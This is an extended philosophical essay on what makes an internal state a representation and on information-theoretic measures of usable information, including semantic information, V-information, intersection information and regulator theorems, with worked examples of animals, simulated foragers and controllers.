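A fox might dig for a vole it can hear, stalk a rabbit it can see and tip over a dustbin it can smell. These episodes have no stimulus or movement in common, but each time the fox has a way to get food and takes it. Someone who knows that the fox is hungry can predict that it will go after the rabbit, without knowing which muscles it will use.

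Animals also make mistakes, so Bennett had to loosen this description. The relevant situations are those that seem, to the animal's senses, like ones in which it could get food, and the relevant movements are those that would probably have brought it food if they had been. A fox that pounces on a rustling plastic bag is therefore still looking for food. By contrast, Bennett imagined a sea creature that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. All its behaviour consists of one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus, so we have no reason to say that it wants food or thinks that food is near. For the same reason, a frog that merely snaps at whatever is small, dark and moving has no beliefs about flies.

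Bennett accepted that this is a matter of degree. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett had imagined giving a thermostat an eye of sorts, to spot people shivering, and an ear, so that someone could tell it how cold it was. After enough such additions, "it thinks the room is cold" would cover occasions that have no simple fact about a metal strip in common. Ryder (2009), in *Problems of representation I*, reads Dennett as already close to Bennett's position. On this reading, the intentional stance is legitimate only where it predicts better or more simply than the alternatives, and for an ordinary thermostat the design stance does just as well. But when a Labrador hears its owner say "Walkies!", she can predict, using the intentional stance, that the dog will get excited, and perhaps fetch its leash by going round the table instead of crashing into it. To predict this in any other way, she would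 need to know a huge amount about the dog's insides.

The unity condition is a good answer to the objection that Dennett has to credit every thermostat with beliefs. But it concerns what we can say about the whole animal based on its behaviour. As Ryder points out, on Dennett's view the dog could in principle be in a different internal state every time it fetched the leash, and we could still truly say that it believed it was going for a walk. A representation is an internal state, so we also need to know what a state has to do to count as one.

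### Ramsey's job description challenge

Ramsey argued that theorists who posit representations must show that the states in question do what representations do. He called this the job description challenge. In his example, a biologist claims that an organ contains a pump but explains that the pump only absorbs a chemical, so he has found something more like a sponge. Tonneau (2011) repeats the example in *Metaphor and Truth*, his review of Ramsey's book.

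Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, sets out Ramsey's account of what a state must do to count as a representation. It must be about something, it must be able to be wrong, and what it is about must be relevant to what it causes. The theorist also has to explain in mechanical terms how a state meets these conditions. The explanation can't assume that something in the head reads the state and understands it, because we would then have to explain how that reader understands anything.

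Definitions of representation that mention only use are too broad. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed that one thing designates another, relative to some process, if, when the process takes the first as input, its behaviour depends on the second. Ramsey objected that when his digestive system takes in a cold beer, its behaviour often depends on what he ate earlier, yet the beer doesn't designate that food.

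Ramsey mainly criticised what he called the receptor notion of representation, on which a state represents whatever reliably sets it off. He thought many such states are mere relays. A gun's firing pin, for example, reliably responds to a pull on the trigger and makes the gun fire. Dretske also required the state to have the function of responding, but the pin meets this requirement, because gunmakers put it there to respond to the trigger. Yet the pin does not represent the trigger. If someone drops a gun and it goes off, we could say that the pin falsely represented the trigger as pulled, but this adds nothing to saying that the gun went off by accident.

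If this is right, it applies to a good deal of neuroscience. According to *Representation Re-construed* (Akagi, 2018), Ramsey thought that only the receptor notion justifies describing edge-detecting cells in the visual cortex, fly-detecting cells in the frog or the prey-detecting mechanism of a Venus flytrap as representations. It would also apply to the state that makes Dretske's blue jay turn away from monarchs.

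Ramsey gave another example of the difference between exploiting a correlation and using it to represent something. He might plant a tree where it will shade his garden at a certain time of day. He chooses the spot because the shadow depends on the position of the sun, but he uses the shadow to keep cool. If he used it as a sundial, it would represent the time.

Morgan replied that Ramsey's argument shows only that being a receptor with a function is not enough to make a state a representation. The state may still represent something for some further reason. For example, fruit flies have heat-sensitive neurons that help them avoid extreme heat. As with the shade of the tree, the point of the arrangement is to keep cool, but the neurons may achieve this by giving the fly information about where the heat is. Similarly, someone who reads a weather forecast to decide whether to take an umbrella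 still learns whether rain is likely.

This seems correct, but Ramsey's challenge remains. Someone who says that the fly's neurons represent heat and that the firing pin represents nothing still has to identify a further reason for the difference.

### Maps and models

Ramsey thought that maps and models do meet the challenge. Artiga (2024) explains the reasoning in *Understanding Structural Representations*. Maps are about as clear a case of representation as we have, so a brain mechanism that works the way a map does has a good claim to be a representation too.

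One of Ramsey's examples was a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside it. As the car moves forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the front wheels, so the car steers itself along an S-shaped road. No one has to interpret the groove. It guides the car successfully because its bends come in the same order and proportions as the bends in the road. If the groove curves left where the road curves right, the car will leave the road at that bend, and the mismatch explains why it left the road there. So the groove can be about the road, it can be wrong about the road, and its being wrong affects what the car does.

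But resemblance of this kind is easy to find. If we ignore enough detail, a map of the New York subway may have the same structure as some group of neurons, which it doesn't represent. Ramsey answered that the task we are explaining determines what the structure models. If we are explaining how a rat finds its way through a maze, its inner map is a map of the maze. Morgan objected that this seems to imply that a rat's map isn't about anything in particular until a scientist studies the rat.

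He preferred an account by the psychologist Randy Gallistel, who required three things of a system A that represents a system B. A must be homomorphic to B, causal connections between B and A must keep it so, and A must guide the animal's behaviour towards B. A homomorphism is a mapping φ from the states of one system to the states of another that preserves relations:

if *R*(*a*, *b*) holds in the first system, then *S*(φ(*a*), φ(*b*)) holds in the second,

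where *S* is the relation that corresponds to *R*. In a thermometer, for example, *R* might be "is a higher column than" and *S* "is a higher temperature than". The mapping can send several states of the first system to one state of the second, and it need not reach every state of the second, so an imperfect model can still qualify.

### Morgan's case that receptors are maps

Gallistel's conditions also admit receptors, as the example of the thermometer suggests. The thermostat's strip bends further the more the temperature changes, so the relations between its possible positions match those between possible temperatures. Even a receptor with two states has a very simple structure of this sort. Morgan compared the oil light on a car's dashboard with a fuel gauge. The light makes fewer distinctions, but both are measuring instruments. Gallistel also requires the structure to guide behaviour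 towards what it models. This is much the same as Dretske's requirement that an indicator control movements whose success depends on what it indicates. Morgan concluded that whatever satisfies one account satisfies the other.

His main example was the circadian clock, a chemical cycle of roughly 24 hours that daylight keeps in step with the earth's rotation. Gallistel had called it perhaps the simplest well-documented case of the kind of structure he had in mind, and Dretske also counted such clocks as representations. A cavefish from Somalia, whose ancestors lived for millions of years without sunlight, has a leftover clock with a period of 47 hours. This clock helps regulate the fish's metabolism but does not track anything outside the fish, so it is not a representation on either account.

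Plants have circadian clocks too. Morgan used the mallow *Lavatera cretica* to answer a possible objection, that a real model, unlike a mere detector, can work while cut off from what it models, as a person can plan a route at home. The mallow's leaves follow the sun by day. Overnight they turn back to face the place where it will rise, and they keep doing so for several days in the dark. Similarly, *Arabidopsis* uses its clock to prepare its chemical defences for the hours when insects feed, even without light. If someone turned the mallow's pot round at midnight, the leaves would presumably face the wrong way at dawn, because the clock would have guided them wrongly while the sun was not there to correct it.

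Morgan concluded that structural representation, even when it can work offline, is not what distinguishes mental representation, because a mindless plant can have it. To explain how we remember last summer or imagine the next one, we will need a richer notion of representation. But one can also argue that if receptors and maps are the same kind of thing, and receptors are only relays, then maps in the brain are only relays too.

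Tonneau was similarly sceptical, but for a different reason. A piece of driftwood that happens to match the route to a nearby lake represents nothing until someone uses it as a map. Tonneau asked who uses the maps that are supposed to be in the brain, and doubted that the question has a good answer. The toy car is at least a partial reply, since the groove steers it without a user who understands the groove. But Tonneau would dispute that this amounts to using the groove *as* a representation.

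A weakness in Morgan's argument, though, is that the two accounts coincide partly because of the version of the structural account that Morgan chose. By Gallistel's second condition, Ramsey's own example may not be a structural representation at all, because nothing about the road alters the groove in the toy car, unless we count the maker who cut the groove to fit. There also seems to be a difference between having a structure and exploiting it. The thermostat responds only to whether the strip has passed one point, and would work equally well if the relations between its other positions were scrambled. A navigator who measures the distance between two towns on a map relies on the relation between the marks, and can do so even for towns she has never travelled between. On Shea's account, structural correspondence matters only when the system exploits it in this way.

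Andy Clark, whose idea Ryder discusses, made another suggestion about where representation becomes useful. He called a problem "representation-hungry" if it has either of two features. The system may have to act on something absent, as an ant does when it walks the right distance straight home across a featureless desert, whatever path it took on the way out. Or it may have to respond alike to things with no obvious physical likeness, as a person does when recognising many different acts as wicked. In the second case, it is natural to expect the various inputs to lead to a common inner state, which then guides the response. This is Bennett's unity condition applied to the inside of the system. The mallow's clock deals with an absent sun, but there is no sign that it brings together inputs as varied as the sounds and smells that mean food to a fox.

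### The hard problem of content

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin, in *Radicalizing Enactivism* (2013), raised an objection that applies to both maps and receptors. As they understood it, a state has content only if there are conditions under which it would be true or accurate. A correlation can hold to a greater or lesser degree, but it has no such conditions. The number of rings in a tree trunk correlates with the tree's age, but this does not give the rings content about the age, any more than it gives the age content about the rings.

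Suppose a system uses a correlation between one of its internal states and something in the world. This gives the state new effects, but Hutto and Myin found it hard to see how new effects could give truth conditions to a state that had none. A theorist could say that information is more than correlation and already has content, but would then have to explain where that content comes from in a world of physics and biology. Hutto and Myin called this the hard problem of content. As Rupert (2018) summarises their charge, the structures that naturalistic theories describe do not contribute to behaviour *as* representations. Hutto and Myin accepted that organisms respond to things in the world in ways that evolution has shaped. They thought that a frog can be directed at flies in this sense without having any state that is true or false of the flies.

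Theorists who rely on function can reply that they don't derive truth conditions from correlation. On Millikan's account, a state's truth condition is how the world must be for the state's consumer to perform its function. That condition can hold or fail on a particular occasion, whatever the state correlates with. It fails, for example, when the magnetic bacterium is near a bar magnet.

This answers the argument about correlation, but Hutto and Myin can reply that it gives the wrong kind of condition. Many biological devices work only when the world is a certain way, and we don't describe them as misrepresenting the world when it isn't. Morgan reports that Millikan took the flow of adrenaline to represent a situation that calls for strenuous activity, because its function is to prepare the body for such situations. Ramsey thought this was no more representational than a kidney filtering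 blood, and Kim Sterelny worried that on Millikan's view saliva would represent food.

Saliva is a hard case for the theory because calling it "false" would only restate that the mouth watered and no food came. Calling a state wrong explains more when many activities depend on that state. An animal with a wrong record of where its burrow is may flee in the wrong direction, carry food to the wrong place and dig in the wrong bank. These failures involve different movements, but they all follow from one mistake about one location, and correcting the record would fix them all. This is a reason to distinguish the error in the state from the failures in the animal's behaviour.

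Hutto and Myin could still call the record misdirected rather than false. But if they accept that it has a correctness condition that explains all these failures, it is unclear how much they still disagree about, apart from whether only creatures with something like language can have truth conditions in the full sense.

Akagi answers Ramsey differently. *Representation Re-construed* gives conditions for *ascribing* representations and explains what special purpose the ascriptions serve. Akagi says this account is more about the person ascribing the representations than about the system that has them. It may well explain why neuroscientists find it useful to talk about edge detectors, but Ramsey wanted to know what the cells do.

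### Whether the chess program has a rule about its queen

So far we have assumed that if a system has information about something, some part or state of it carries that information. Dennett questioned this in a 1977 review of Fodor's *The Language of Thought*. He had heard the designer of one chess program say of a rival program that it thought it should get its queen out early. This was useful to know, since an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But the program contained no explicit rule about bringing the queen out.

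Ryder explains how this can happen. The program works out the consequences of each possible move, gives the move a number and plays the one with the highest number. No part of the calculation adds points specifically for bringing the queen out early. The habit results from lines of the program written for other purposes. In the usual terms, the program represents *explicitly* what is in its lines of code and data structures, and represents only *implicitly* that it should get its queen out. Similarly, a clockwork model of the solar system has a part whose position shows where Mercury is, but no separate part that shows that Mercury moves faster than Venus, since that follows from how the gears fit together.

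Ramsey rejected implicit (or "tacit") representation altogether. According to Tonneau, he argued that if a disposition to behave in a certain way were enough for representation, a vase would represent the fact that it breaks when hit hard. This is a fair objection to treating every disposition as a representation. Dennett's example does not depend on that view, because the designer's remark is true and useful whether or not we say that the program represents its preference.

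Fodor held that mental states involve explicit representations, and his best-known argument starts from how easily we combine them. John can believe that the sun is bright, but he can also hope it, fear it or pretend it, and the same goes for nearly any other proposition he can entertain. Ryder compares this with a box from which a child can produce any Mr Potato Head on demand. We would expect the box to contain one potato with interchangeable parts rather than thousands of complete figures. Similarly, it is reasonable to suppose that John's mind contains one representation of the sun's being bright, to which he can take different attitudes. The same argument applies to the parts of the thought. Anyone who can think that the rain is wet and the snow is cold can also think that the rain is cold and the snow is wet, which suggests separate representations of rain, snow, wetness and coldness.

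The argument is an inference to the best explanation, so its strength depends on how freely the creature combines pieces of information and puts them to different uses. It is strong for adult humans but weak for a frog, which may have only one use for its information about small moving things.

Fodor also replied directly to the queen example in *Psychosemantics* (1987). He argued that a system's rules for thinking may be built in without being explicitly represented, but the things it thinks *about* must be explicitly represented. The chess program calculates over positions on the board, and it could not do so unless something in it stood for each position. This seems right about the program, and it shows that the example is narrower than it may look. The preference for bringing the queen out early is a fact about how the program uses its information about the board, not information about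 anything outside the program.

Explicit representations do not have to be in one place. Morgan notes that a conventional computer may scatter the pieces of a symbol across its memory, and that they form one symbol only because of how the processor reads them. He thinks people who insist on explicitness tend to picture a word printed on a page. Dan Lloyd's *Popping the Thought Balloon* uses brain scans to raise a related doubt about whether contents belong to distinct inner states. It tabulates 35 experiments that measured brain activity during different tasks, and finds that each of 38 areas of the cortex was involved in about five of them on average. This counts against the idea that each area has one job of its own. It is weak evidence against separate representations, because one area contains a vast number of neurons, and because a representation that several processes can use ought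 to show up in several tasks.

A better test is whether one can change a single piece of information and leave the rest alone. If someone altered the chess program's entry for the position of the opponent's knight, the program would play as if the knight were on the new square. The program has no such entry for its habit of bringing its queen out early. To remove this habit, a programmer would have to add a rule or adjust the values that produce it, and adjusting those values would probably also change how the program plays its other pieces.

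## Measuring usable information

Altering one entry in a chess program and watching it play shows whether the program uses that entry, but not how much information it uses. Several groups have tried to put a number on this. They build on Shannon's measure of correlation, mutual information, which for two variables *X* and *Y* is

I(*X*; *Y*) = Σ p(*x*, *y*) log₂ [ p(*x*, *y*) / (p(*x*) p(*y*)) ],

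where the sum runs over every pair of values. The ratio compares how often two values occur together with how often they would do so by chance. If the variables are independent, the ratio is always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0. The unit is the bit, which is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### An animal with two cells

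Suppose an animal's food is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Two cells in its brain, A and B, can each be in a "left" or "right" state. Each cell's state matches the food's location 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. The animal goes to the side that matches A's state.

For either cell, the two matching combinations (food left and cell "left", food right and cell "right") each have a probability of 0.45, and the two mismatches each have a probability of 0.05. By chance, all four would have a probability of 0.25. The mutual information between the cell and the food is therefore

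0.9 × log₂(0.45/0.25) + 0.1 × log₂(0.05/0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits.

A and B are the same by this measure. But suppose an experimenter scrambles a cell by giving it, on each trial, its state from another trial picked at random. The cell is still "left" as often as before, but its state is no longer related to the food. Scrambling A cuts the animal's success from 90% to 50%, whereas scrambling B changes nothing. So the animal uses the information in A but not the information in B, which is merely present, like the climate record in a tree.

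Reading B as well would not help this animal find more food. When the cells agree, either one is enough, and when they disagree, each is equally likely to be right. The two cells together carry about 0.74 bits, but the extra 0.21 bits only indicate how confident the animal should be. That would help only if the animal could do more than go left or right, such as stopping to look again when it is unsure.

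A second animal differs from the first only in that it reads B when A falls silent. While A is active, scrambling B still changes nothing. If the experimenter silences A, the animal still finds its food 90% of the time, but if she then scrambles B too, its success drops to 50%. Since the animal could switch to B without being rebuilt, the information in B was usable all along, provided that A does sometimes fall silent in this animal's life.

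An experimenter who only tested the second animal by silencing A would see no drop in success and might wrongly conclude that the animal does not use A.

The same problem affects every test of this kind, whether on a brain, a robot or an artificial neural network. If altering a state has no effect, a backup may have made up for the loss. Ruling out backups requires altering states in combination, and there are soon too many combinations to try. Twenty cells form 190 pairs and over a million subsets.

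### Information that a system needs in order to persist

In this example we decided that finding food was what counted as success. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, wanted a measure that would apply to any physical system, including those for which nobody has set a goal. They defined semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to go on existing. (Dennett was among the people they thanked for helpful conversations.)

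To apply the definition, one divides the world into a system and its environment, chooses a period of time, and chooses a "viability function", which measures to what extent the system still exists at the end of that period. One then compares the system's actual viability with the viability it would have if the system and the environment each started in the same states as often as before, but were paired at random. The value of the information is the viability lost when the pairing is random.

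Swapping rocks between fields does not make them more likely to crumble within a year, so a rock's information about its field has almost no value to it. A hurricane is more active, but it would also be about as likely to last the next hour above a different patch of equally warm sea. A bird that has hidden its food, however, is much more likely to die if it is moved to an unfamiliar forest.

Scrambling all of a system's information does not show which parts mattered. Kolchinsky and Wolpert imagined a system with 1,001 bits of information about its surroundings. One bit identifies which of two places contains food, and the other thousand make no difference to the system's survival. To isolate the bit that matters, they scrambled the information partially, merging some states of the environment so that the system could no longer tell them apart. They then looked for the merging that removes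 the most information without reducing viability. The remaining information is the semantic information.

They worked this out for a simulated agent in the middle of a row of five places, one of which contains food. The agent starts out knowing exactly where the food is, which takes log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits. But it can eat food in its own place or an adjacent one, so it needs to know only whether the food is at the far left, at the far right or in one of the three middle places. That takes about 1.37 bits, so roughly 60% of the agent's information is semantic.

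Kolchinsky and Wolpert chose negative entropy as their viability function. Entropy measures how widely a system's probability is spread over its possible states. Only a minute fraction of the ways to arrange a bacterium's atoms make a living bacterium, so a system that is likely to be alive must have low entropy. But low entropy does not guarantee that a system has survived, because it can keep its entropy low while becoming a different kind of thing. As they pointed out, a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy.

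The definition does not refer to the system's history, unlike Millikan's theory and Dretske's later one. Swampman would therefore have semantic information as soon as his senses began to keep him out of danger.

However, a system can behave intelligently in ways that don't affect how long it lasts. A chess computer uses information about the board to choose its moves, but if someone scrambled that information, the computer would lose its games and last just as long. So by this definition it has no semantic information about the board, even though it meets the "usable information" part of Dennett's condition. We could replace survival with winning, but then the scientist would be supplying the goal, which the definition was meant to avoid.

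The account of error is also doubtful. Kolchinsky and Wolpert held that their framework allows for misrepresentation because information can have negative value. Their example is a mutant bacterium that senses where the food is and swims the other way. But this bacterium's mistake is in its action, since it senses the food correctly. Cell A is wrong on one trial in ten, though its information is valuable to the animal overall. A misrepresentation is a state that is wrong on a particular occasion, while the value of information depends on how a system uses it over many occasions.

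They did recognise the difficulty about backups. If an agent knows of several sources of food but has time to reach only one, it can lose its information about any one of them without doing worse. Several scramblings are then equally good, so the method gives no single answer to what the agent's information is about.

### A forager with a faulty sensor

Five years later, Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, including Kolchinsky, applied the idea to a standard problem in ecology. *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023) simulates a forager crossing a square field with about a thousand items of food. The forager burns fuel at a constant rate, dies when its tank is empty, and gains a tenth of a tank from each item. It moves in a straight line until it senses food within 4 units, then turns towards it, and it eats any food within 1 unit. The paper defines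 the forager's viability as its expected lifetime.

The team scrambled the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor. At noise level η, the forager's heading is off by a random angle of up to η × 180° either way, so its aim is perfect when η is 0 and its direction is random when η is 1. Each time it detects food, it gains log₂(1/η) bits about where the food is. The team ran 10,000 foragers at each of 200 noise levels.

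Noise made almost no difference to the foragers' lifetimes up to a threshold, beyond which they fell steeply. The threshold follows from geometry:

η = (1/π) arcsin(*r*/*R*),

where *r* is the distance at which the forager can eat and *R* the distance at which it can sense. With *r* = 1 and *R* = 4, this gives a noise level of about 0.08, an error of up to 14.5°, and about 3.6 bits per detection. A forager that heads for food 4 units away and is wrong by less than 14.5° will still pass within 1 unit of it. Better aim only shortens the journey a little. A perfect sensor would supply infinitely many bits, because one can specify a direction ever more precisely, but the forager can make do with fewer than four.

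The threshold stayed the same when the team changed the forager's speed, and also when the forager wandered at random between detections instead of going straight. The lifetimes themselves did depend on speed. Below the threshold level of noise, runs averaged about 750 time steps, which is some fifteen times as long as a full tank lasts. For a forager whose sensor is pure noise, Sowinski and colleagues derived the expected lifetime

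*V* = (*s*/*μ*) / (1 − *v*/*v*\*),

where *s* is the fuel it starts with, *μ* the rate at which it burns fuel, *v* its speed, and *v*\* a limit set mainly by how much food the field produces. At the speed in their main simulation, and starting with half a tank, it would last about 0.8 of the time that a full tank lasts.

As *v* approaches *v*\*, this lifetime grows without limit, because the forager finds food by chance fast enough to replace the energy it uses in moving. In a rich enough field, a forager can therefore persist without any information about where the food is. This is a weak counterexample to Dennett's condition, since the same forager would starve in a poorer field, and reaching a goal in only one kind of environment is weak evidence of intelligence. But it does mean that a system's success alone does not show that it has information about anything.

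### Information that a class of predictors can use

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, started from a different weakness of mutual information. Suppose an army intercepts its opponent's encrypted messages. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but they are useless to anyone without that power.

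Their measure therefore specifies who is doing the predicting. One chooses a class of predictors, 𝒱, such as all linear formulas or all neural networks of a certain size. Each predictor *f* takes an observation *x* and assigns a probability to every possible value of *y*. Its penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the value that turned out to be true. The uncertainty that remains is the average penalty of the best predictor in the class:

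H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*) = inf over *f* in 𝒱 of E[ −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) ].

The 𝒱-information from *X* to *Y* is the amount by which seeing *X* reduces this penalty,

I_𝒱(*X* → *Y*) = H_𝒱(*Y* | ∅) − H_𝒱(*Y* | *X*),

where ∅ stands for seeing nothing. If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this is simply mutual information.

In Shannon's theory, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. A decrypted message has the same mutual information with an opponent's plans as the encrypted one, assuming the encryption can in principle be undone. But if 𝒱 is a class of programs that can read ordinary language but cannot break codes, decryption raises the 𝒱-information from about zero to a substantial amount. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that the processing only makes the existing information more usable.

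A variation on the two cells shows how this happens. Suppose the food is on the left whenever the cells are in the same state and on the right whenever they differ. Neither cell alone carries any information about the food, but together they carry the full bit. A predictor that can only add up separate evidence from each cell can do no better than guess, so the 𝒱-information for the class of such predictors is zero. If we add a third cell that is active whenever the first two match, the 𝒱-information rises to one bit. Similarly, Xu and colleagues observed that an image-recognition system cannot add to the information the pixels carry about what is in the picture, but can extract features that make the answer easier to predict. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the converse point that a representation may contain a lot of information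 in a form so convoluted that whatever comes next can use little of it.

The value can be negative on a single occasion, as *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, because the best predictor may do worse with its input than without it. In the original example, a predictor that rightly puts 90% of its confidence in cell A gains 0.85 bits each time A is correct and loses 2.32 bits each time A is wrong. Such a loss is closer to misrepresentation than a negative overall value is, because it occurs on a particular occasion. But it still measures how badly the cell misled the predictor and doesn't measure whether the cell's function is to indicate food.

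𝒱-information resembles the quantity Dennett needed because it measures information that is usable by someone, namely a class of predictors that the researcher chooses. The system under study may be nothing like those predictors. Ring widths can have plenty of 𝒱-information about past rainfall for a class of simple formulas, even though the tree cannot use it. Likewise, cell B has 0.53 bits for any class that can read a single cell, even if nothing in the animal is connected to B. Conversely, an animal that compares its two cells could use information that a class of additive predictors would miss. Researchers who train probes on the internal activity of neural networks run into both problems.

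One could try to choose 𝒱 to match the system, by including only the predictors that the rest of the animal's brain can compute from these cells. "Usable" would then mean something close to what Dennett meant. But this requires detailed knowledge of the brain, and the definition still uses the *best* predictor in the class, which may not be the one the animal has. As with the sheikh's English lessons, if the animal could learn to read B but has not, we would have to decide whether to include the predictors it would have after learning.

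### The part of a neural signal that reaches the choice

In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) wrote that neuroscientists had mostly studied how neural activity relates to a stimulus separately from how it relates to an animal's choice. The exact timing of a neuron's spikes may carry a lot of information about a stimulus, but a later circuit may be unable to use that information if it has no record of when the stimulus began. Panzeri and colleagues proposed reserving the term "neural code" for features of neural activity that carry sensory information the animal uses to choose what to do.

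A feature can correlate with both the stimulus and the choice even if its information about the stimulus does not affect the choice. For example, a cell might fire faster when the food is on the left, and more regularly when the animal is in the habit of going left. If later circuits respond only to the regularity, the cell's information about the food does not affect the choice.

Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, turned this into a measure called intersection information. It rests on a notion of shared information. The information about the choice *C* that the stimulus *S* and the neural response *R* share, written SI(*C*: {*S*; *R*}), is what one could learn about the choice from either of them. Oddly, *S* and *R* can share information about *C* in this technical sense even if they are independent of each other,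 in which case the response says nothing about the stimulus. To exclude such cases, the measure also considers the information about the stimulus that the response and the choice share, and takes the smaller of the two:

I_II(*S*; *R*; *C*) = min{ SI(*C*: {*S*; *R*}), SI(*S*: {*R*; *C*}) }.

The result is never greater than the mutual information between any two of the three variables.

Pica and colleagues applied this measure to recordings from 299 neurons in rats that were telling textures apart with their whiskers. The rats were right about 77% of the time. The analysis depended on their mistakes, because if a rat never errs, its choice always follows the texture, and information about one can't be separated from information about the other. Spike timing and spike rate carried about the same amount of information about the texture. But about 80% of the information in the timing was also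 reflected in the rat's choice, compared with about 30% of the information in the rate.

This makes it plausible that the rats used spike timing, but does not prove it. For the first of our two animals, which never reads B, the formula gives 0.53 bits for cell A and 0.32 bits for cell B. B scores well above zero because it tracks the food, as does A, the cell that controls the animal. Pica and colleagues acknowledged that their measure cannot distinguish a signal that contributes to the choice from one that merely correlates with the signals that do.

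In this case one could tell that the animal ignores B without intervening, by looking only at trials with the food on the left, where B doesn't predict which way the animal goes. But if A and B tended to be wrong on the same trials, B would predict the choice on those trials too, and only scrambling B would reveal that the animal ignores it. Panzeri and colleagues therefore recommended using the statistics to decide which features to test, and then manipulating those features while the animal performs the task.

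### What the observer has to choose

Using intersection information requires choosing which features of the neural activity to measure and which of several competing definitions of shared information to adopt. For 𝒱-information, the main choice is the class of predictors. Even the simple scrambling test requires choosing what to replace the original state with, as the difference between scrambling A and silencing it shows.

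Semantic information depends on more choices than any of these measures, including where the system ends and how long a period to consider. In the first animal, the two cells together carry 0.74 bits about the food, and the only partial scrambling available is to merge "left" and "right", which would starve the animal. So all 0.74 bits count as semantic, including what B contributes, although the animal never reads B. If we treat B as part of the environment instead, the figure falls to 0.53 bits. The period matters because a bird's memory of where it hid its winter food doesn't help it survive this afternoon.

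Kolchinsky and Wolpert conceded that the viability function is "exogenously determined by the scientist". They thought this less troubling than choosing a goal for the system, because one can define viability for anything from a rock to a galaxy, and because a system can achieve almost no goal without continuing to exist. Sowinski and colleagues, by contrast, called viability "endogenously defined". Both descriptions are partly right, since the forager's lifetime follows from how it and its field work, but the team chose to measure it. Kolchinsky and Wolpert also suggested, as future work, that one could choose the boundary and the period objectively by searching for those that give the most semantic information, and perhaps discover agents in the physical world that way.

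All of these measures also depend on the range of situations they cover. Suppose the food is on the left nine times out of ten. Cell A is as reliable as before, but it now carries only 0.21 bits about the food's location, because that location is less uncertain to begin with. An animal that follows A still succeeds 90% of the time, and so does an animal that ignores both cells and always goes left. If the food is then on the right nine times out of ten, the animal that follows A still succeeds 90% of the time, but the one that always goes left succeeds only 10% of the time.

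## Theorems on whether a capable agent must model its environment

A fixed habit such as always going left succeeds only while circumstances suit it. This suggests that a system that succeeds in enough different circumstances, or at enough different tasks, must have information about its surroundings. People have tried to prove versions of this claim since 1970. A sufficiently general proof would let us infer from an agent's competence alone that it meets the minimal condition. The existing theorems are narrower, and "model" means quite different things in different theorems.

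### Good regulators

In 1970 Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby published a paper whose title claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In their set-up, a regulator responds to a system's state, and the state and response together determine an outcome. A good regulator minimises the outcome's entropy, making the outcome as predictable as possible.

Suppose the system is the weather outside a greenhouse, and the outcome is the temperature inside at noon, which is 20°C on 60% of days and 25°C on the other 40%. On hot days, some of the regulator's responses lead to 20°C and others to 25°C. If it always used a response that leads to 20°C on those days, the split would become more uneven and the entropy would fall. So the best regulator never mixes responses that lead to different outcomes in the same weather.

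An optimal regulator may still mix responses that lead to the same outcome. If opening a vent and drawing the blinds both bring the greenhouse to 20°C on a hot day, a regulator that chooses between them at random does as well as any other. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as "unnecessarily complex". Each remaining regulator has exactly one response to each kind of weather, and Conant and Ashby counted this mapping from weather to responses as a model. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, point out that the proof therefore covers only some good regulators, despite the title of Conant and Ashby's paper.

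Even for those, the conclusion is weak. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object in *General agents contain world models* that the mapping may assign the same response to every state. If the greenhouse stays at 20°C in any weather as long as the vent is shut, a vent rusted shut is a good regulator and, by this standard, also a model of the weather.

A later theorem by Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd is more informative about when regulation takes information. As the LessWrong post *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?* explains, it compares controllers that respond to the state of the environment with controllers that act blindly, though only for a single step and with lower entropy as the only goal. The comparison is

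(entropy removed with information) ≤ (most entropy removable blindly) + I(*X*; *C*),

where I(*X*; *C*) is the mutual information between the state *X* and the controller's action *C*.

Suppose a caretaker has to leave a lamp off, and it is equally likely to be on or off when he arrives. If his only control is a button that reverses the lamp's state, and he cannot see the lamp, he will leave it on half the time whatever he does. He needs one bit of information about its state to be sure of success. If the lamp instead has a switch with a marked "off" position, he can succeed every time without that information. The amount of information a task requires therefore depends on the available actions, so a proof that regulators need information has to rule out actions like the marked switch.

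### The internal model principle

Control theorists have a stricter result, the internal model principle, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. Suppose, for example, that a car's cruise control adds 100 newtons of engine force for every km/h the car falls below its set speed. On a hill that takes an extra 400 newtons to climb, the car will settle at 4 km/h below its set speed, because only an error of that size makes the engine supply the extra force. If the device adds *K* newtons per km/h and the hill takes an extra *d* newtons, the error settles at *d*/*K*. Raising *K* makes the error smaller but never removes it.

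Engineers solve this by adding an integrator, which keeps a running total *T* of the error over time. The force is now

*K* × (current error) + *L* × *T*,

where *L* is another constant. As long as the car is too slow the total grows, and the force grows with it. The car can settle only when the error is zero, and by then *L* × *T* must equal *d*. The total has therefore come to carry information about how steep the hill is.

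According to the principle, a controller that removes the error completely, even when the car differs slightly from its design, must contain a mechanism that can generate the kind of disturbance it counteracts. An integrator with no input holds a constant value, so it suits a constant slope. On a road that rises and falls regularly, the controller would need an oscillator with the same frequency.

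This is a good example of usable information in a distinct internal state. If an engineer reset the total to zero halfway up the hill, the car would slow down. When the road levels out at the top, the total still suits the hill, so the car goes too fast until the speed error corrects the total. But the principle requires a model only of the *kind* of disturbance, not of the road ahead, and a driver who doesn't mind losing 4 km/h on hills doesn't need that model. Virgo and colleagues remark that attempts to generalise such results often seem to need strong assumptions.

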